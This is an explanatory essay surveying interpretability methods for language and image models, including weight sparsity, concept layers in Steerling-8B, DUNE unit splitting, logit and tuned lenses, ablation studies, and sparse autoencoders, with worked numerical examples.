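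The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The pruning test is also fairly lenient, because it only requires a circuit to work when all other nodes are held at their average values. A stricter test gives the other nodes values taken from random text, and Gao and colleagues found this much harder to pass in early experiments.

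Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their predictions and simplified their circuits. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

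They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then translated this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, which involved predicting a colon. The bridges are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach again requires the second model that separable units were supposed to make unnecessary.

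### A layer of labelled concepts

A researcher still has to work out what each unit in a weight-sparse model means. The designers of a concept bottleneck model avoid this work by training each unit in one layer to match a label. Guide Labs used this idea in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it released in February 2026. The model uses diffusion, filling in hidden tokens a block at a time instead of always predicting the next one.

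Guide Labs first needed labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. Its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how a language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. The company grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts, covering topics, tone and other properties of text, and trained another model to label the rest of the text. Other models therefore produced most of the labels that define Steerling's units, and people checked only small samples.

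The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final hidden state, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the embeddings of the known, labeled concepts, each multiplied by its activation. An embedding is a learned direction, and an activation is a number between 0 and 1. The part u is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is what k and u leave out.

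The model computes a token's logit by multiplying h by that token's output weights, W. Since this step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit = k · W + u · W + ε · W

A single concept with activation p and embedding K adds exactly p × (K · W) to the logit, just as an ordinary unit would, but the concept has a label. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute at each token, which keeps the list fairly short. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the main concepts behind one part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

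On text held out from training, the known and discovered concepts together accounted for 87.6 percent of the prediction, and the remainder for 12.4 percent. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 84 percent for the concepts. The measure adds the absolute values of the three parts, so it can understate the remainder's importance. For example, if the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the logit is 2. The concepts score 90 percent, although the remainder supplies half of the logit.

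The 87.6 percent also includes discovered concepts, whose meanings somebody still has to find. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) finds them by listing the tokens whose logits each concept's embedding raises most. One discovered concept promotes British spellings, and another promotes words for "you" in six languages. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model that judged the concepts from their top tokens and names rated the two groups about equally crisp.

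### What an exact sum can and can't establish

A LessWrong forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The linear path seems to address this objection because each concept adds a term to the logit. For example, removing a term of 0.4 lowers the logit by exactly 0.4.

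However, the sum would be exact for any concepts, even random directions, because the remainder is defined as ε = h − k − u. The output weights therefore receive the same vector h that they would receive without the concept layer. Removing a concept's term changes the output only if ε stays at its old value.

Removing the remainder gives better evidence, because the model must then predict from the concepts alone. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The company had encouraged this result by randomly dropping parts of the remainder during training.

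An earlier design had no remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a model that passed only k + u to the output, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. But when Guide Labs compared the two designs in models with about 1 billion parameters, leaving out the remainder reduced capability so much that the company kept it. The remainder therefore seems useful, even if some benchmarks hardly depend on it.

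### When a concept carries more than its label

A concept can affect the output and still carry information that its label doesn't cover. Researchers call this concept leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues described it in concept bottleneck models in 2021. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

Leakage can happen because an activation can take many values, while its label records only whether the concept is present. Suppose the "sports" activation is 0.99 in text about women's sport and 0.90 in text about men's. Both values fit the label well, with losses of about 0.01 and 0.11. If the difference helps the model choose between "she" and "he", the improvement in its predictions can outweigh the small extra loss. The contribution of "sports" to the logit of "she" would then be numerically exact, but a person who read only the label would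 misunderstand it.

Steerling's labels leave extra room for this because they apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens, and do not mark which tokens express the concept. The model calculates the probability that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pₜ is the concept's activation at token t. If the activation is only 0.02 at each of 150 tokens, the formula gives a probability of 95 percent. The concept then matches its label for the passage although it is nearly off at every token. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a concept's activation means at one particular point.

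The linear path doesn't prevent leakage, and Guide Labs treats the accuracy of a label as a separate condition from the accuracy of the sum. Its main defence against leakage is to replace the model's predicted activations with the correct labels during part of training. When the rest of the model receives only the labels, it can't learn to use extra information in the activations.

Guide Labs made this replacement every time at the start of training and half the time later. In the last 150 billion tokens, it reduced the rate to zero so that the model would learn to work with its own predictions, as it must when people use it. By the end, the known concepts kept their meanings mainly because of the penalty for mismatching the labels.

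The published measurements don't settle how much leakage remains. The known concepts detect their labels well, with a passage that has the concept scoring higher than one without it in 96.2 percent of comparisons. But a concept that also carried information about gender could detect its label just as well. Ismail and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels and found that they did better from the concept part of the representation than from the rest. This shows that the information about each label is mostly in the part meant to hold it. Testing for leakage would mean trying to predict something like gender from concepts that are not supposed to carry it.

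Guide Labs also measures how much the known and discovered concepts overlap. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, when the model had to rely more on its own predictions. A revised penalty later reduced it by 19 percent. This measure only compares one group with the other, so it is weak evidence about leakage within the known concepts.

The closest test of meaning checks whether the tokens that each known concept promotes fit the concept's label. A language model rated the fit, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This test would catch a "sports" concept that mainly promoted pronouns, but it could miss one that promoted sports words while small changes in its activation encoded something else. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that this rating improves mainly with more training data, while label detection improves mainly with model size.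 The result comes from families of smaller models, and the company trained the 8-billion-parameter model only once.

Even if every label were accurate, the concept layer would explain only the last step of the computation. The transformer layers below it are ordinary, so they can still spread concepts over many units. A person can see that "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score, but not how the model detected that the text was about risk.

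### Splitting the units of a trained network

Weight sparsity and concept layers both require training a model from the start. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) instead split the units of a trained network into smaller subunits that always add up to the original. They called an earlier version of the method ELUDe.

The method assumes that when a unit responds to two unrelated things, different units in the previous layer drive it in each case. For example, a unit that responds to both dogs and violins might have weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three earlier units, which respond to fur, to strings and to any object in the foreground. On a picture of a dog, the earlier units have activations of 1, 0 and 1, so their contributions (activation times weight) are 2, 0 and 1. On a picture of a violin, the activations are 0, 1 and 1, and the contributions are 0, 3 and 1.

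DUNE collects the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and calculates this list of contributions for each one. It scales the lists to the same length, so that only the proportions matter, then groups similar lists together. The clustering algorithm determines the number of groups from the data and can leave out unclear cases. Each group becomes one subunit, and here there are two, one for dogs and one for violins.

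The method then divides the original weights between the subunits. If an earlier unit matters much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group clearly dominates, the subunits share the weight equally. In this example, the dog subunit gets the weight on fur and the violin subunit gets the weight on strings. The foreground unit matters to both groups, so each subunit gets half its weight. The dog subunit ends up with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5.

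| Picture | Earlier units | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Dog and violin | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Some other object | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns always add up to the original unit's value, because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights. The unit's nonlinear function comes after this sum, so the network's output doesn't change. You can't tell from the original unit's value, 3 for the dog and 4 for the violin, which one is in the picture, but you can tell from the subunits' values. Both subunits are slightly active for any object in the foreground, so neither responds only to its own object.

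Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, an image model, replacing the units in its last layer with eight times as many subunits. One of their scores measures the similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly. It rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. Part of the gain may come from how the score works, because it judges similarity from a model's internal representation and DUNE forms its groups from signals inside the network.

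A second score is more relevant to reading a single input because it covers weak activations as well as strong ones. It measures how well a description of one concept predicts a unit's activation across all the images, and it rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Both results are averages over three random samples of the data the method used to form its groups.

The subunits can also be edited separately. In an image-captioning model, the researchers found the subunits that pushed the model most strongly towards answering "yes" to questions such as whether a picture contained a cake. Suppressing these subunits removed the cake from captions and preserved more of the other things in the picture than suppressing whole units did.

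The method doesn't yet apply to attention heads. It also treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may represent the same concept. It finds only concepts that appear among a unit's strongest activations, so a concept that activates the unit weakly may never get a subunit.

DUNE also separates only what a unit detects. The next layer still receives the sum through the same write column, so an activation of 2 has the same effect on the rest of the network whether it comes from the dog subunit or the violin subunit. The subunits can show why the unit fired on a given picture, but understanding how it affected later layers requires studying the original unit.

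## Can the meaning of a built-in detector be read off directly on a given input?

A unit can switch cleanly between 0 and 1 and still respond to a confusing mixture of things. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin listed the tokens that most strongly activated selective attention channels in a middle layer. For one channel the list was "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea", which suggests a detector of abstract concepts. For another it was "regardless", "going", "the" and "not", which have no obvious connection. Only about half of the lists made sense.

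*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* provides an argument that a channel with a confusing list might still have one clear meaning on any particular input.

### Does a mixed unit have one meaning at a time?

In a network that uses ReLU, each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input. For example, a tiny network might turn a number x into ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1). When x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 3x − 2. The network follows one linear rule as long as the same units stay on. In a real layer, the activations that share a rule form a flat-sided region called a polytope.

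Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the on/off state of just one unit, so the rest of the network transforms their activations similarly. The paper infers that nearby activations probably have similar meanings. A direction with several meanings would then pass through several regions, each with its own meaning.

To test this, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* grouped nearby activations in an image classifier and in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Most of the groups had one recognisable subject, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA code. Polytope boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A commenter on the online version pointed out that even a network with random weights has polytopes. But the difference in density appeared only after training, so the boundaries do seem related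 to meaning.

Identifying which region an input falls in requires the activations of the whole layer, because one unit's activation is compatible with many regions. The image classifier had a unit that responded to both dog noses and metal poles, so an activation of 3 could indicate either. If the other units place the picture in a region full of dog pictures, the unit is presumably responding to a nose, but that inference depends on reading the other units too.

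A picture of a dog tied to a pole is harder still. The region it falls in might have one meaning, "dog beside a pole", but we still wouldn't know how much of the unit's activation comes from the dog and how much from the pole. Sharkey, who co-wrote the paper, has said that a small region means "one thing on one level of abstraction" and that this one thing could be a combination. So the argument supports reading a whole layer on one input, but it supports reading a single unit only when the rest of the layer, or the input itself, rules out all but one of the unit's meanings.

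The researchers also didn't specify how small a region has to be, and they left open how to extend the argument to attention and to units that change gradually, as Oskin's do. Oskin's papers adopt the idea and measure whether a unit switches decisively and whether a person can name what it writes, but they don't measure how often a mixed unit has a single meaning on one input.

### Detecting is different from naming

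In the learned-gate model, 78 percent of feed-forward operands passed the selective test. A person can usually tell whether one of these operands is on for a given input, but still has to find out what its being on means.

One way to read a detector's meaning is to collect the tokens that activate it, and another is to look at the words that its write column promotes. The two can give different answers for the same unit. One unit in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* detects comparatives and promotes "than", the word that tends to follow them. Its average activation was 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than", so the write column alone would wrongly suggest that it detects "than".

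A similar unit fires on "neither" and promotes "nor". In the phrase "neither quick nor", its activation on "neither" was 0.57. The unit has a fading memory, and if that memory halves every 1.5 tokens, about 0.36 is left at "quick", where the model has to predict "nor". A person can follow this whole mechanism on one input, but few parts of that model were so clear. Oskin's rough estimate, which he considers a minimum, is that people could name the parts containing about 2 percent of its parameters.

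His two July papers seem to conflict over which half of a unit is easier to read. *Legible-by-Construction* describes what units detect as polysemantic and what they write as clean. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes detection as clean and naming as the harder problem. This is partly because the papers use "clean" differently. In the earlier paper, it means that the tokens on a list have something in common, and in the later one, it means that the unit switches decisively. The selective test measures only the switching, so a unit that was fully on for "regardless", "going", "the" and "not" and off otherwise would pass easily.

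### Two lenses for turning a write into words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the model's last step early. In that step, the model multiplies the residual stream by a table U, which has one row per token, to get the logits. The logit lens multiplies a unit's write column c by the same table:

scores = U · c

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the unit would promote if what it writes reached the output unchanged. If they are "most", "greatest" and "biggest", the unit promotes superlatives.

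The logit lens often fails in the middle of a network, where the model may store information along different directions from the ones the last step uses. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the last step uses (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If a middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (−1, 0), the logit lens will label a unit that writes "cat" as a "dog" unit. Changing every point (x, y) to (y, −x) before applying the lens fixes this, because (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

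The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction of this kind for each layer. It uses many examples to fit a linear map (plus a constant) from the layer's state to the network's final state, then applies U. In Oskin's model, the logit lens decoded middle layers with accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and a learned linear lens raised this to between 0.30 and 0.36.

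With the logit lens alone, 38.7 percent of feed-forward units promoted a recognisable category of words. When Oskin also counted units that he could name with the tuned lens, the figure rose to 65.3 percent. In one layer it rose from 15 to 73 percent. He could not name about 35 percent of the units with either lens.

The 78 percent counts operands, of which each double unit has two, while the 38.7 percent counts double units (7,131 of 18,432), so Oskin's conclusion that the model names only about half of what it detects should be treated with some care. Allowing either lens also gives each unit two chances to produce a sensible list, so a few of the extra names may be accidental.

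The tuned lens has a more basic problem. Oskin fitted it to predict the end of the computation, so the words it produces may reflect what later layers usually do with a signal. If a unit in an early layer marks superlatives and later layers often turn that mark into "worst", the lens may label the early unit "worst". The lens is also a second model that has to be trained, though a much simpler one than a sparse autoencoder, so a name that depends on it doesn't come directly from the unit.

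We shouldn't expect better lenses to let us name what every unit writes. In the last layer, only about 10 percent of units had a nameable write. The tuned lens changes almost nothing in that layer, so the way directions are stored can't explain the low share. Oskin found that units there make small adjustments to the scores of many tokens, with no obvious theme. In the middle layers, different units seem to use different directions, so using one map per layer makes some units easier to read and others harder.

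Attention was harder to interpret than the feed-forward layers. Half of the attention operands were selective, but only 18 of the 72 heads in the deeper half of the network could be read cleanly. Of these, 15 fitted one of seven categories, such as place names or quantities.

A high readability score can be a sign that training went badly. In September 2026, Oskin measured how well the weights of units in ordinary GELU models identified the inputs that drive them. The five successful training runs scored between 33.6 and 38.4, while the three that failed to reach normal quality scored between 40.7 and 49.2. The failed models also had less variety in their early-layer representations, which may have left fewer distinctions for a person to read.

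### From "best of times" to "worst"

Given "It was the best of times, it was the", one of the models in *Legible-by-Construction* predicted "worst" with 83 percent probability. Oskin split that token's logit into the contributions of individual attention heads and feed-forward units. He labelled each large contributor by the words it promoted, and noted where "worst" ranked among the model's 50,257 tokens on that contributor's list.

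About three-quarters of the total came from attention heads and set-operation units, and the rest came from the model's ordinary GELU units. A unit in the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0) promoted superlatives such as "most", "greatest" and "best", with "worst" in 9th place. A unit in layer 8 promoted negative words such as "not", "instead" and "less", with "worst" in 39th place. Oskin reads the prediction as a superlative combined with a negation. Each attention head contributed little, at most 0.77, compared with 2.14 for a leading feed-forward unit.

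The attribution doesn't establish this explanation. The superlative unit promotes both "best" and "worst", so the explanation depends on the negation unit accounting for the choice between them. Showing that would require comparing the negation unit's contributions to the two words, or removing the unit to see whether the model then predicts "best". The published attribution covers only "worst". For two of the six largest contributors, "worst" ranked below 1,000th place, so their labels do little to explain why they raised the word's score.

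The sentence also opens *A Tale of Two Cities*, so the model may have seen it many times in training and learned it as a fixed phrase. An unfamiliar sentence with the same structure would be a better test of whether the model combines a superlative with a negation.

An ordinary GELU model gave the same answer, and the logit lens worked on it too. Its feed-forward outputs promoted superlatives in layer 10, with "worst" ranked second, and words such as "hell", "dead" and "crime" in layer 11. Finding the main ingredients of the answer therefore did not require the built-in structure.

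It also shows the two operands that each unit combines. In the negation unit, one operand is itself a negation detector, which makes sense. The superlative unit computes "A and not B", where A and B both detect determiners, words like "the" and "my". This formula is exact and a person can name all its parts, but Oskin doesn't claim to understand why it produces superlatives.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also examines the learned-gate model on the same sentence. The logit lens shows words related to the answer only in layers 9 to 11, but the tuned lens shows "worst" in layer 3 and "opposite" in layer 5, where attention also picks up "ever", "imaginable" and "possible" from the earlier phrase. The paper concludes that the middle layers determine that the answer should be an opposite superlative, and the last layers choose the word.

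The tuned lens helps less than the comparison suggests. Oskin applied the logit lens only at the end of the prompt, but for each write he applied the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words. Searching several positions makes a relevant word more likely to turn up by chance. In layer 3, "worst" came fifth in a list headed by "confusion" and "highlight", and someone who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to pick it out.

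### Why "than" follows "bigger"

The clearest example in the same paper is the prompt "The cat is much bigger", which the model continues with "than". Oskin compared three models by their effective number of contributors, which measures how widely the prediction is spread over components.

| Model | Effective contributors to "than" | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GELU | about 1,200 | Spread thinly, though some neurons recognisably respond to comparatives |
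| Learned gate | about 31 | An attention head reading "bigger" (+3.0) |
| Learned gate, decorrelated | about 15 | A unit that fires on "longer" and "more" (+2.9), an attention head reading "bigger" (+2.9), a unit that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker" (+1.9) |

In the decorrelated model, one sentence explains the prediction: two units detected a comparative, a head read the word "bigger", and all three raised the score of "than". The same three components contributed most in every comparative prompt Oskin tried, including "the results were more significant". This reading is more convincing than the one for "worst" because it holds on new sentences and the connection between what the units detect and what they promote is obvious.

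Oskin attributes the advantage to the smaller number of contributors, since he could label the ordinary model's neurons too. A list of 15 names is more useful than a list of 1,200, although the larger number depends heavily on how cancelling contributions are counted. He trained each of these models only once, so another run might give a somewhat different list.

Other predictions don't have such a short explanation. After "They will never", the model predicts "be", and the contributions to that prediction are spread over hundreds of components. Oskin found the same for "not" and for many function words and punctuation marks. Short explanations appeared when feed-forward units drove the prediction and the model was confident. Function words and punctuation make up a large part of ordinary text. The prediction of "than" can be read directly, but Oskin doesn't report what share of all predictions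 has a short explanation.

### Removing one unit and removing them all

Logit contributions miss indirect effects, so Oskin also used ablation, mainly on the "A and B" outputs of the double units, which he calls intersection units. Setting a single one to zero in the learned-gate model typically did not change the loss, but removing all of them from every layer raised it by 0.65 nats. This multiplies perplexity by about 1.9, so the intersection units matter a great deal as a group.

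Removing one unit may barely change a signal for two different reasons. The signal may come from 100 copies of the same detector, each adding 0.01. Removing one copy lowers the signal only from 1 to 0.99, but a person could learn what the signal means from any of the copies. Or the signal may be a weighted sum of 100 units that respond to different things. Removing one again makes little difference, but a person couldn't learn what the signal means from any single unit.

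To distinguish these cases, Oskin recorded the combined output that a layer's intersection units add to the residual stream, as a table with one row per token and 768 columns. If all the units are copies, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the table has rank 1 and can be rebuilt from one pattern. If the units do different things, the table has a higher rank and needs more patterns. Oskin then removed the units' combined output, put back a version rebuilt from a limited number of patterns, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

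In layer 0, four patterns restored 95 percent of the effect. About 180 units shared each pattern, and the best single unit correlated with it above 0.9. Reading a single unit works well here because many others carry the same signal. In layers 9 and 10, restoring the same share took about 256 patterns. Each of the important ones combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with the pattern at only 0.4 to 0.7.

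Oskin concludes that late layers distribute their concepts over many units. The high rank alone doesn't show this, because 256 units that each detected a different thing would also require 256 patterns. The low correlations are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because a pattern that is efficient for rebuilding the table may mix the signals of several units even if each unit has a plain meaning of its own.

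He therefore also tested some specific features, comparing the best single intersection unit in layer 10 for each feature with the best weighted combination of all the intersection units in that layer. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random token with the feature above a random token without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Feature | Best single unit | Whole group |
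|---|---|---|
| Newline | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

One unit detects newlines perfectly, and another is nearly as good at digits. The best unit for capitalised words is much less reliable, and ranks a capitalised word below an uncapitalised one in a quarter of comparisons. All five features are visible in the text, so a person can find them without looking inside the model. People would most want a unit to detect features that the text doesn't show directly.

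Oskin could not find those features on single units. His clearest example is a signal for the start of a clause or sentence, which responds to words such as "But", "If" and "When" and to punctuation around reported speech. It involves 21 units, none of which reproduces it alone, and the logit lens gives no word for it. The decorrelation penalty made units easier to edit, but it did not concentrate abstract concepts like this one in fewer units.

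### The strongest signal may not matter

Starting with the most active units would have been a mistake when reading Oskin's model on a single input. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the intersection units' activations, and a single unit reproduced that pattern perfectly. But in layer 10, putting back only the strongest pattern restored just 3.7 percent of the lost performance. The prediction depended mostly on many weaker patterns.

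This also shows a limit of the selective test. The test requires a unit's activation to vary, whether or not the rest of the network uses it, so a unit that carries only the strong but nearly useless pattern could pass. For explaining a prediction, ranking units by their effect on the output is better than ranking them by their activation.

Even then, ablating one unit at a time can miss a feature that matters. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, one unit in layer 0 distinguished function words such as "the" from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then removed from the layer's output the whole direction that separates the two kinds of word, including what other units add along it. The loss rose 148 times as much as when he removed a random direction of the same size. He concludes that this unit's firing is good evidence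 that the model is using the feature, but not that the unit caused the prediction.

### Watching a unit for safety

The difference between evidence and cause matters less for monitoring, where a person may only need to know that a feature is present. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin suggests raising a flag when a particular detector fires, logging which detectors are active on an input, or allowing an action only if some feature is present. He presents these as directions for research and has not yet tested whether a detector keeps its meaning on unfamiliar kinds of text.

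His later results suggest that a feature with many copies, like those in layer 0, is easy to monitor this way because any good copy will do. When a concept is spread over 21 units, one unit can stay off while the concept is active, so an inactive unit would not be safe evidence that the concept is absent. A monitor would have to combine the activations of all 21, and someone would first have to find the right combination.

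## How does a learned dictionary of features explain one input?

To read a concept spread over 21 units, a person has to know how to combine them. A sparse autoencoder learns such combinations for a whole layer at once, without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. For any new input, it rewrites the layer's activation as a short list of features, each with a strength.

### From an activation to a list

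Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strength of each feature i from the activation x:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a row of learned weights and b_i is a learned constant. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, d_1, d_2 and so on, plus another constant, c:

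x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

The encoder row therefore settles when a feature fires, and the decoder direction settles what it adds, much like the read row and write column of an ordinary unit. Training lowers the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Multiplying each strength by the length of d_i prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by halving the strength and doubling the length of d_i.

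Suppose a layer has three units and a dictionary of four features. Each feature's encoder row equals its direction, and all the constants are zero. On the last token of "The cat is much bigger", the layer's activation is (2, 1, 1). The strength of the "comparatives" feature is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The dot products for "computer code" and "legal text" are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

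| Feature | Direction | Strength | Effect on "than" per unit of strength | Contribution to "than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Animals | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Computer code | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Legal text | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Left over | (0, 0, 1) | – | – | −0.5 |

The two active features add up to (2, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the activation is 6, so the dictionary accounts for five-sixths of that squared length. If λ is 0.1, the loss on this token is 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 1.3.

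To compute the last two columns, we assume that this is the final layer and that (0.7, 0.6, −0.5) is the direction that raises the logit of "than". The contributions then add up to 1.5, exactly what the original activation gives. The layer represented a comparative and, less strongly, an animal. The comparative raised the logit of "than", and a part of the activation that the dictionary has no feature for lowered it.

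The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. Reducing the strength of "comparatives" from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training would push the strength below 2.

### What the list leaves out

In the example, the leftover part is a sixth of the activation's squared length, but it cancels a quarter of what the features contribute to "than". The leftover can therefore matter for a particular prediction even when the overall reconstruction score is good. As with the remainder in Steerling, the sum would be exact with any dictionary, even a random one.

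Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The active features may therefore have left a large share of the variance, up to 35 percent, unexplained.

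A larger dictionary helps less than its size suggests. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of the features never fired in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, leaving the largest with roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million. The researchers also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. A rare concept adds little to the average loss, so training is less likely to produce a feature for it, even if the concept matters a great deal on the input a person wants to explain.

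Logit contributions like those in the table also leave out what later layers do with a feature, which matters a great deal halfway through a model. A researcher can include these effects by ablating the feature, which means subtracting f_i d_i from the residual stream and rerunning the rest of the model.

### Explaining the layer but not the neuron

The list explains the layer's activation as a whole, but it may not explain any single neuron. In the example, the first neuron's activation of 2 is the sum of 1.2 from "comparatives" and 0.8 from "animals". A real dictionary can have hundreds of active features, and many of them may contribute to the same neuron. The explanation of that neuron's activation would then be a long sum of unrelated terms, even if every feature had a perfect label.

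This is a smaller problem than it seems for explaining a prediction. Later layers receive only what the block writes to the residual stream, not the neurons' activations, so understanding the write is enough to understand the block's part in the prediction. A layer of Oskin's small model has four times as many feed-forward units as the stream has numbers, so many different patterns of activation produce the same write. A dictionary trained on the write avoids using features on differences that have no effect on the rest of the model, as one trained on the neurons may do.

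It does matter to someone who wants to monitor or edit that neuron, because the dictionary replaces neurons with a different set of parts.

### Why a label is not yet a reading

Features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model summarise the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The summary describes what activates the feature. As with ordinary units, the feature's effect on the output may not match that description.

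*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, describes a feature that fires on the word "the", especially in materials science writing. The feature raises the scores of words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", which often follow "the" in physics papers. This effect helps explain why the feature is so specific. On a particular input, it is more useful to know that the feature made "magnetic" more likely than to know that the current word was "the", which is already visible in the text.

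Templeton and colleagues tested feature labels in two ways. For example, they took a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and had another language model rate how well the activating texts fitted the label. They also changed the feature's strength to see whether the original model's behaviour changed accordingly. They chose features that were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how often a typical label is right.

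In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study features using weights and no example texts. To find which tokens would activate a feature, they compare its encoder weights with the embedding of every token. To find how it affects the output, they apply the logit lens to its decoder direction. They count a feature as having a clear meaning in words if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

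On the output side, about 24 percent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B, open Google models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, which guaranteed that half of that layer's features would pass each test. Features that failed are not necessarily meaningless.

The changes from layer to layer are more reliable, since they stayed much the same when the researchers moved the cutoffs. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent set of words, but more than half did in the last layer. Many early features responded to particular input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. A label based on inputs may therefore describe an early feature well but miss what a late one does.

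Ablation results support the output labels. When Liu and Deng removed a feature that had passed the test, the logit of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The medians were 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of the same size that had failed. They tested each feature on the input that activated it most strongly, so the effect on an ordinary input is probably smaller.

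Some features mainly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend, and a list of output words can't show this. The researchers used the weights to predict which features would do this, then removed them. Removing features predicted to change what a token attends to had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of removing matched features. For features predicted to draw attention to a token, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large. On a single input, a feature with no obvious output words may therefore be the reason a head attended to the right earlier word.

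### Would another dictionary give the same list?

The features in a dictionary depend partly on chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises three relevant studies. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the features still spanned similar spaces, even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that varied between runs carried little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and clustered in small subspaces that did recur.

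The last result is the best defence of the method. Two dictionaries may identify the same plane as important but use different axes within it, as with the rotated units described earlier. But a person reading one input sees the axes, so they get a different list of features from each dictionary, even though neither list is wrong.

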